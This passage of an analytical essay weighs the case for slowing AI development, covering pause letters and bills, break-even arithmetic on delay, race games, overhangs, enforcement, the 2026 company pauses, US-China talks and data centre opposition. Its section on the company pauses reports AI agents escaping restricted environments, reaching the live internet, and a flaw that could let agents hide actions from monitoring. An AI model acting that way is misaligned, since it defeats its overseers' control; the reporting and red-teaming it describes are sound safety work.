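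The pause letter came three months later. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers at DeepMind, according to The Decoder. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Many critics took it for an attack on AI as a whole, so the organisers explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they didn't want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. No major company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared. When the six months were over, the Future of Life Institute credited the letter with starting a worldwide conversation about AI risk. That claim is fair, but it describes a much smaller result than the pause the letter had asked for.

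PauseAI, a protest group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a longer halt than the letter proposed. It campaigns for a treaty that would stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

The Future of Life Institute also organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which doesn't mention particular models or months. This made it easier for people with little else in common to sign. More than 71,000 have done so, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. But the statement is vague about who would decide whether scientists agree and how much public support is enough. A small group of stubborn experts on either side could make scientific agreement very hard to judge.

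Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could force companies that broke it to dissolve. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In a summary described by MeriTalk, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that it covers some models already on sale.

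"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of AI companies, asks for the ability to slow AI development down but takes no position on when to use it. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. The signatures don't show that most AI workers want a slowdown. Early figures that thezvi reprints show that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, and some signatories said outright that they opposed stopping.

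Soares thought the letter far too gentle. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the letter, because stronger wording would have lost it important signatures. That seems right for a letter meant to show governments that people at rival companies shared a worry. But because the wording was mild, we can't infer from the signatures how many signatories think extinction is likely.

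Amodei's September essay went further than the letter by asking for a slowdown now. His sequel at the end of November outlined five principles for a law, and the reaction showed that supporters of a slowdown were still far apart. Casar answered that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and that he and Sanders already had a bill to do it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, liked the essay but didn't believe that Anthropic would act on it. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the company had lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. To test Anthropic's sincerity, he proposed that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that the company then say publicly whether it supports it.

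## How much delay a given risk would justify

Proposals for slowing AI down range from a few weeks' delay to an indefinite ban. Andreessen is right that people may die waiting for a useful technology, but a delay that makes AI safer also saves lives. Comparing the lives lost with the lives saved takes only simple arithmetic.

### The break-even sum

Let N be the number of people alive, D the number who die each year, and f the share of those deaths that advanced AI would prevent. Let T be the length of the delay in years, and R the amount by which the delay cuts the chance that AI kills everyone. Counting only deaths among people now alive, the delay pays if:

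R × N > f × D × T

The left side is the expected number of lives the delay saves, and the right side is the number it costs.

About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, out of roughly 8.2 billion people. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, f is 1, and a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.2 billion). Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would justify waiting a year, but lowering it from 10% to 9.5% would not.

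Setting f to 1 strongly favors the case for speed. New drugs need trials and factories, and many people already die of diseases that existing drugs would cure. Doctors could also keep using the AI they have during a delay, so f should include only deaths that the delayed systems alone would prevent. If f is 0.2, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by only 0.15 percentage points to be justified.

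| Length of delay | Deaths in that time | Break-even cut in risk if f = 1 | If f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 7 million | 0.09 points | 0.02 points |
| 90 days | 15 million | 0.19 points | 0.04 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.76 points | 0.15 points |
| 5 years | 310 million | 3.8 points | 0.76 points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 points | 1.5 points |

The first two rows match Anthropic's delay and the longest waiting period Amodei proposed. Neither would delay the whole world by that long if rivals kept going, so the actual loss and benefit would both be smaller. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the last row might fit the AI Futures Project's proposal to put it off until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

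The calculation also limits how long a delay can be justified, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% and f at 1 shouldn't accept a delay of more than about seven weeks, even if it made AI perfectly safe. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, the limit is 26 years.

In practice the limit would be lower, since researchers probably solve the easier problems first. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of work removes a tenth of whatever remains. The first year cuts the risk by 2 points, the fifth by 1.3 and the tenth by 0.77. If f is 1, the tenth year of delay is barely worthwhile and the eleventh isn't, so the best delay is ten years. People would then go ahead with a risk of about 7%. If f is 0.2, the best delay is 25 years. If the risk starts at 5% and f is 1, even the first year of delay isn't worthwhile.

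### Counting years of life

Counting deaths treats a child killed by AI and a 90-year-old who dies of pneumonia as equal losses. Many people would rather count the years of life lost. Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left to live, which is what each person would lose in an extinction. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If AI could give each of them ten more years, their deaths would count a quarter as much as deaths from extinction, and the break-even for a year's delay would fall from 0.76 percentage points to 0.19.

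If AI could also stop ageing, anyone who died during the delay would miss out on centuries of life, but so would everyone whom a badly made AI killed. If a successful AI would give each survivor 1,400 years, that number appears on both sides of the sum and cancels out. The break-even therefore returns to roughly 0.76 points, or slightly less, because some of the people who died waiting would have died anyway when the AI went wrong. Very long lives are a powerful reason to build superintelligence eventually, but they don't make a short delay much more harmful than a simple count of deaths would indicate.

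### What faster growth is worth

Delay also costs money. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. His model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which a journal published in 2024, supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a small chance of ending the world. Society chooses how many years to use the AI before switching it off for good. Another year is worthwhile as long as:

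δ × v < g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. American officials and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

As people grow richer, v rises, because life becomes more pleasant and another dollar adds less to it. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich they are. If γ is 2 or more, extra consumption cannot raise wellbeing above a fixed limit.

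Suppose δ is 1%. Then society should use the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10, with these results:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In Jones's model, a planner with a risk aversion (γ) of 1 who faces a 1% annual risk of extinction (δ) would run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to make everyone 55 times richer if it survives. If δ is 2%, the same planner should switch the AI off at once. A year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption in the model, so the expected annual loss is 12%, which is more than the 10% annual growth the AI provides. Jones says both values of δ are "completely made up".

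The more averse people are to risk, the smaller the chance of extinction that even unlimited wealth would justify. With risk aversion (γ) set at 2, the wellbeing of today's average American is 6 on Jones's scale, and the upper limit is 7. Infinite consumption would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

Jones's rule can also account for the growth lost to delay. If economies would grow at 10% a year with advanced AI and 2% without it, waiting a year would forgo about 8% of extra consumption. Dividing that by v, here 6, gives a break-even risk reduction of 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the break-even for lives lost to delay. Someone who expects AI both to end all deaths and to bring 10% growth should accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk by at least about 2 points. That threshold would fall over time, because v rises as people grow richer.

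The simple model assumes that the danger never falls, however long people wait, which is an important gap for anyone considering a pause. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include safety work during a pause. It also adds growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting risk. In 2025 Houlden found an error in the code behind the results on pausing. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile under some settings.

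Jones also found a large exception to his cautious results when AI lowers death rates. The benefits, like the risks, are then measured in years of life. Doubling a rich person's money makes them much less than twice as well off, but doubling their lifespan could make them nearly twice as well off. So even people who would refuse to risk extinction for wealth might accept a large risk of it for longer lives.

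### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom takes up that exception. He thinks building superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a fatal illness more than it does Russian roulette, since everyone alive will die anyway if nothing changes. Without superintelligence, in his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. Launching it now would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone, x, satisfies:

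(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These numbers come from comparing launching now with never launching, so they are not a reason to launch now rather than in five years. Bostrom therefore builds a second model, in which safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. The table shows some of the delays that would maximize the life expectancy of people alive today.

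| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the danger is high and safety work is fairly slow. If the work is very fast, people soon finish the useful part. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, so people may as well go ahead unless the danger is extreme.

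For a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the earlier calculation gave a delay of ten years, but Bostrom's table gives eight months. Nearly all of the difference comes from the death rate. Because people have 40 years left on average, he assumes that one in 40 dies every year, which would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough to live for decades more, so spreading the deaths evenly greatly overstates how many would die during a short delay. With the real death rate, his formula gives about eleven years instead of eight months, or a little less if we account for today's population growing older. This matters a great deal because he ends up recommending short delays.

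Bostrom also tests how other assumptions change his answer. In the same example, if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years, since distant centuries of life no longer count for much. If superintelligence would also make life twice as good, they should launch it at once. If they also have a moderate dislike of gambling with their lives, the best delay is 1.1 years. If doctors could slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, it could be worth waiting for decades.

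### When a short delay buys the most

Bostrom advises moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pausing before using it widely, because he thinks researchers would learn fastest when they could study the real system. In one version of the model, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. At that initial rate, a 3.6-month pause would cut a 20% risk to about 14%. By the simple count of deaths, the pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

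If Bostrom is right about these rates, pausing for a few months at the right moment is worth more than pausing for years beforehand, and people should hurry towards that moment. But the rates are guesses, and the argument also depends on somebody being able to pause at that moment. If competition would make a late pause impossible, a less productive early one might be the only option.

He also adds safety tests, which a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch when the results are good enough, rather than on a fixed date. In one of his scenarios, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let people go ahead early. In another, it lengthens the delay from 1.3 years to 3.2. This supports rules like Amodei's that make permission depend on results, provided a company would wait if its system failed.

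The best delay also differs from person to person. Someone of 85 may not live through a ten-year pause, while a healthy child almost certainly will. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the delay. But if only the rich got the treatments, everyone else would share the danger and get little in return.

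### People who don't exist yet

Most critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object to what it leaves out. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls its accelerationism "abhorrent". The paper's models count only the length and quality of the lives of people who already exist. Commenting on the online version, Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people want other things too, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another commenter said that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

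Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this point of view as the whole truth. He wanted to work out what follows from one plausible part of morality, but the answer depends heavily on the part he left out. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the justified delay grew from eight months to eleven years, and those who waited could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

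Giving future people the same weight as present ones can justify much longer delays. Suppose humanity would last another billion years if it survived AI. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then add an expected ten million years of human history, while waiting a year would lose at most one year. Bostrom himself argued similarly in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that even very long delays could in theory be best for humanity overall if they lowered existential risk.

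Even this view doesn't justify waiting forever, because other things could destroy humanity in the meantime. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would end those dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the example where a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, delay meets that condition for about 29 years. Binder (2021) made a similar comparison in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and concluded that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish people should be willing to accept a higher risk, since they would die of old age anyway.

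In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments shouldn't rely on the argument from future generations, because it implies that people should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices, and democratic governments can't ask that of their voters. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

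American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of national income per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, this could justify spending 5% of national income every year on reducing it. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even without counting future generations. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of a year's income to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

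Spending and delay are partly substitutes. If $50 billion of research would cut the risk as much as a year's pause, people should fund the research instead of pausing. But Jones's totals and the case for a delay both depend on how much the money or the time would reduce the risk.

### The number nobody has measured

Statisticians can count deaths, and economists can estimate what people will pay to avoid them, but nobody has measured R. That would require knowing how likely AI is to kill everyone if people launch it at one date, and how likely if they launch it a year later. Nobody can observe either chance.

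A survey could ask researchers for both numbers, but their answers would be guesses. Experts disagree so widely about the danger itself that their answers are unlikely to distinguish a cut of half a percentage point from a cut of one point, which is the precision needed to judge a year's delay if f is 1. People with strong views need less precision. Someone who thinks the risk is 50%, and that ten years of work would halve it, expects a cut of 25 points. The break-even is 7.6 points, so they should favour the delay even if they have overestimated its benefit by a factor of three.

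R is probably small if safety methods don't carry over from one model to the next, so evidence that they do would help. R also depends on what people do with the time. It could be negative if a careful company waited while a careless one took the lead. If everyone stopped for a year and nobody learned anything, R would be zero, and anyone whom AI would have saved in that year would have died without any reduction in risk.

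## Whether a slowdown can be brought about

A slowdown might save millions of lives if it happened, yet be impossible to bring about. Someone might want a slowdown but think it hopeless, or oppose one while believing that governments could easily impose it.

People who think AI development can't be slowed usually argue that technological progress is inevitable, or that rivals, especially China, would continue regardless. Other critics think a slowdown is possible but that people would regret it, either because a pause would end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities or because enforcing it would give someone too much power.

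### Inevitable progress

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has published a blunt case for inevitability. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay the water. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, which largely fixes the order in which inventions can appear.
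2. Once the earlier ones exist, somebody soon makes the next. In 1886, for example, an American and a Frenchman who didn't know of each other's work discovered the same way to smelt aluminium.
3. Societies with no contact come up with the same things. The Aztecs had irrigation, currency and cities with street grids before the Spanish arrived.
4. People can give up a technology if they have a good substitute, as with nuclear power, or if its benefits would take decades to arrive, as with human cloning.
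5. AI that replaces workers has no good substitute, and any country that refuses it will quickly fall behind.
6. People will therefore build it, whatever anyone decides now.

The second premise relies on a biased sample, since histories of invention record what people invented, not what they could have invented but didn't. Grace gives the counterexample of Alexander Fleming, who noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Drago gives a counterexample to the third premise in *Technocalvinism*: the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport.

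Drago also complains that nobody could refute the argument, because its defenders can say of any abandoned technology that it never offered a decisive advantage. That's a little unfair. Barnett and colleagues define such an advantage as a quick and overwhelming economic or military gain, so one can check what became of technologies that fit the definition. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects instead that Barnett and colleagues ignore the chance that humanity will get better at acting together.

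Even if all six steps hold, they don't rule out a slowdown. Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible". Their conclusion is a reason to doubt that a prohibition could last for ever, but their argument allows for delaying superintelligence by five years.

### What happened to earlier technologies

| Technology | Who held back | What happened |
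|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop some experiments | Most of the work resumed under safety rules by 1976 |
| Human cloning | Dozens of countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 | Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone |
| Nuclear power | The United States nearly stopped building reactors | France, and later China, built dozens |
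| Genetically modified crops | The European Union allowed farmers to plant almost none | American and Brazilian farmers use them for most of their maize and soya |
| Nuclear weapons | Nearly all countries joined a 1968 treaty to stop their spread | Nine states have them |

The recombinant DNA case is the closest to a pause on AI. The researchers doing the work paused it themselves, agreed on precautions at a conference at Asilomar in California, and then resumed. The pause set them back little, since by 1978 a company had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. But they were a small group who mostly knew one another, and unlike AI developers, they had no investors expecting a return on hundreds of billions of dollars.

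Human cloning is more encouraging, because restraint spread without a worldwide treaty. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, a related step that most countries also forbid, China put him in prison. Grace takes such cases as evidence that very different countries can become similarly cautious on their own, even about a technology that might make them more competitive. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloned workers would take decades to grow up, so no country has lost much by waiting. This is a good reply, and it means that cloning is weak evidence about a technology that could bring benefits within a year.

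Some countries held back on nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops while others went ahead. That was tolerable because a European who distrusts modified maize can mostly avoid it. But a European ban on building superintelligence would protect nobody in Europe if a Chinese or American one escaped control.

Nuclear weapons are the best test of whether people can restrain a technology, because they offer a decisive advantage and have no substitute. Barnett and colleagues count them as evidence for inevitability, since many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are still only nine. Many countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. People controlled nuclear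 weapons much better than the stream metaphor implies, though only after somebody had built and used them. Anyone who thinks the first superintelligence might kill everyone needs restraint to work before it is built.

Barnett and colleagues also mention the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within five years because software spread over the internet. A trained model's weights can spread the same way, since anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing. Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it takes rare equipment and a lot of electricity. So governments have a much better chance of delaying the next model than of taking back one whose weights a company has already published.

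None of this shows that restraint is wise. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, according to Grace, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The case shows that people can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and how much harm such a mistake might do.

### When racing pays

The objection about rivals assumes that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Grace tests this with some simple games. In an ordinary arms race, each side chooses whether to build weapons, which costs one unit. If only one side builds them, it takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's:

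| Arms race | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| A races | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A loses 1 by racing and 10 by holding back. So A should race in either case, and so should B, although both would be better off if neither did.

Now suppose that the "weapon" is a superintelligence, and that if anyone builds one, there is a 50% chance that it escapes control and everybody loses ten units. Otherwise the old rules apply:

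| Race with a 50% chance of disaster | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A races | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each side does best by doing what the other does. A side that races alone gives up one unit for an even chance of winning or losing ten, so it loses one on average and would do better to hold back too. But if the other side races, a side loses ten units by holding back and only six by racing.

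The two tables differ only in what happens to the winner. In the first, coming first is always worthwhile, but in the second, half of the winners lose everything along with the losers. So the case for racing depends on whether coming first with a system you can't control counts as winning.

Grace admits that she made the numbers up, but they are useful for seeing how the decision to race depends on p, the chance of disaster. If the other side isn't racing, racing is worth 9 − 20p, which is better than the 0 from holding back only if p is below 45%. If the other side is racing, racing is worth −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from holding back only if p is below 90%. The game is therefore an arms race when p is below 45%, and when p is above 90%, neither side should build the AI even if the other is trying to.

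These calculations assume that extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad, the 45% threshold drops to about 8%, while the 90% threshold stays the same. A government could then think disaster fairly unlikely and still have good reason to hold back, if its rival held back too.

That condition requires trust. In the second table, a side should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that the other will. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, the threshold falls to 8%. Inspections and open communication can provide some of this confidence, but they help little in the first table, where each side wants to race even if it is certain that the other has stopped.

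Evidence about control would help most in judging which table is closer to the truth. If the methods that control today's models also worked on much more capable ones, p would be small and the first table would be more accurate. If agents kept getting past the barriers meant to contain them, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, that would favour the second. The size of the prize matters too, because racing is more tempting if a six-month lead would let one country dominate the others permanently than if rivals could soon catch up.

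But governments act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. If China's leaders thought the first table described their situation, they would race, and an American president who knew that the second was correct would still do better to race than to stop alone. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fits the first table. Grace suggests that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

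Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, a rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of the other side's safety work also helps the rival. An unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The other side still does best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of coming first, because it is better for a fairly safe rival to win than to win with an unsafe AI. This result depends heavily on the rival using the other side's safety work. Grace says the models probably aren't very good, but they do show that fear of a careless rival isn't automatically a reason to hurry.

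Companies in the same country can coordinate a slowdown more easily than countries can. A law can make all the companies slow down at once, so none has to trust the others to do so.

### The jump after a pause

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or methods that builds up during a pause. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs normally quadruples each year, and a law forbids larger runs for two years while chip factories keep working. The first run after the ban could then use sixteen times as much computing power as the last one before it.

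Without the ban, researchers would have seen the intermediate models and might have noticed problems in them. Grace accepts that steady progress could be safer for this reason. Steady progress would make people less likely to trust a system that turned out to be much more powerful than they expected, and would make it harder for one group to get far ahead of the rest.

But the jump only takes AI to where it would have been without the pause. If people spent the two years learning how to control such systems, they would be better prepared for the larger model than if there had been no pause. A shorter pause would also lead to a smaller jump. At the same rate of growth, a six-week pause would allow a training run only about 17% larger.

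Companies might stockpile fewer chips under a limit, since they would have less reason to buy them for training if they couldn't train bigger models. But they would still want chips to serve customers, and could later use those for training. A law could make companies scale up gradually by raising the limit in steps. If the largest allowed training run doubled every three months, companies would need a year to make the full sixteenfold increase.

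Training methods are harder to control than computing power, because people can think of better ones without training a model. A legal limit on computing power might even push more researchers to look for them. Many could be shown to work only in large training runs, which the law would forbid, but some would be ready to use as soon as the law expired.

The overhang objection is therefore strongest against a pause that does not limit chip production and lifts every restriction at once on a fixed date. It is much weaker against a lasting speed limit, because there would be no single moment when capabilities could jump.

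### Who would police it

To enforce a limit on training, somebody has to know who owns the chips and what they are doing with them. Critics fear that whoever had this job would end up controlling the most important technology in the world, and could use the position to help friends and spy on opponents.

Checking compliance with a slowdown would be a fairly small job for now, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few factories, and only a handful of companies can afford such a run. Inspectors could visit the largest sites, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks what countries do with their uranium without governing those countries.

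Enforcing a slowdown would become more intrusive over time. In a passage that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that suitable chips are everywhere and that knowledge of methods keeps improving. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant data centres. A government could try to prevent this by restricting research on better methods, but it would then be policing what scientists think about and publish.

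So the objection is much more serious for a prohibition than for a one-year pause. An expiry date and court oversight would reduce the danger, although governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended.

Leaving AI alone could also concentrate power. If the race ends with one company or state in control of a superintelligence, it would be far more powerful than any inspectorate. Guillaume Verdon, who fears that his opponents will create a world government, also thinks a large gap in AI power is the greatest danger. Someone who shares both fears can't settle the matter by pointing to only one of them. They have to judge which kind of power people could more easily limit or take back, and an inspectorate that several governments pay for and can close seems the safer of the two. (How far states might go to enforce such a limit against a country that refused is a harder question.)

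### The company pauses of 2026

Some companies stopped parts of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes concern over the attack on Hugging Face and over early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning training of models it planned to release. It also moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It began releasing Astra at the start of September.

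Later that month another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

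OpenAI set the conditions for ending the pause and judged for itself when it had met them. Three weeks later, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

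OpenAI's eleven-day pause was about a tenth of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can do to double, if METR's latest trend is right. The pause didn't bind OpenAI's rivals, who could use those days to catch up or pull ahead. In November, Anthropic decided on a longer delay, putting off pretraining its next model for six weeks or more, but that also applies to only one company.

These pauses still count against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI stopped twice in two months during a close and very expensive race, though no law required it to, and it didn't wait for anyone else to stop. But it had its own reasons to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, since it could face lawsuits and lose customers, and it resumed work once it thought it had fixed the fault. Pausing to reduce a risk that falls mostly on the rest of the world and has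 no foreseeable fix would be much harder for a company, and none has tried it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The aims he listed did not include limiting how fast either country develops AI.

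Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. The agreement could prevent a terrible mistake in a war, but it restricts only how armies use AI and doesn't stop companies from making it more capable.

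China's public position sounds more cautious than America's. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful" with superintelligence, but he opposes any international regulation that would "control or stifle" it. It's hard to know how much Xi's words reveal, because a country that is behind in a race has a reason to recommend caution.

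Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Export controls are the main American policy that deliberately slows anyone's AI development, and they make good sense in the first of Grace's tables, where the aim is to win. They may slow China, but they don't slow American companies, which build most of the leading models. They could also make a joint slowdown harder, if China came to see any limit on AI as another attempt to hold it back.

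The incident channel is more promising. In the second table, each side's willingness to hold back depends on what it believes the other is doing, and two governments that warn each other about escaped agents would learn something about each other's conduct. They would also gather evidence about how often people lose control of these systems. Both need that evidence to know which game they are in. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, with their dispute over chips unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

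### Blocking data centres

The largest lawful attempt to obstruct AI has come from people who mostly aren't trying to slow it down. Across the United States, residents have objected to the data centres that house AI chips by going to council meetings, opposing permits and asking for moratoriums. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that in New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people packed into a room built for 80, and that the council voted unanimously against a data centre less than two weeks after the plan became public.

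The most-quoted figures on local opposition to data centers come from Data Center Watch, a group that tracks it. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. For April to June, the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

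These totals combine projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones over two years. If the same proportions held for early 2026, opponents would have blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion. News reports that towns "stopped" all of it are probably exaggerated.

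Estimates of halted data center investment for July to September vary widely. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives $64 billion. Heatmap, a news outlet with its own database, counts about $130 billion of cancellations in those months and at least $260 billion since January, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Heatmap thinks its count is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose how much they plan to invest.

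By comparison, the largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The ratio of the two figures, about a third, is a poor measure of how much of the industry residents stopped, because a company might have spread the cost of a cancelled project over many years and can often build somewhere else. Many data centres run existing models for customers or have nothing to do with AI, so losing one needn't delay the next frontier model.

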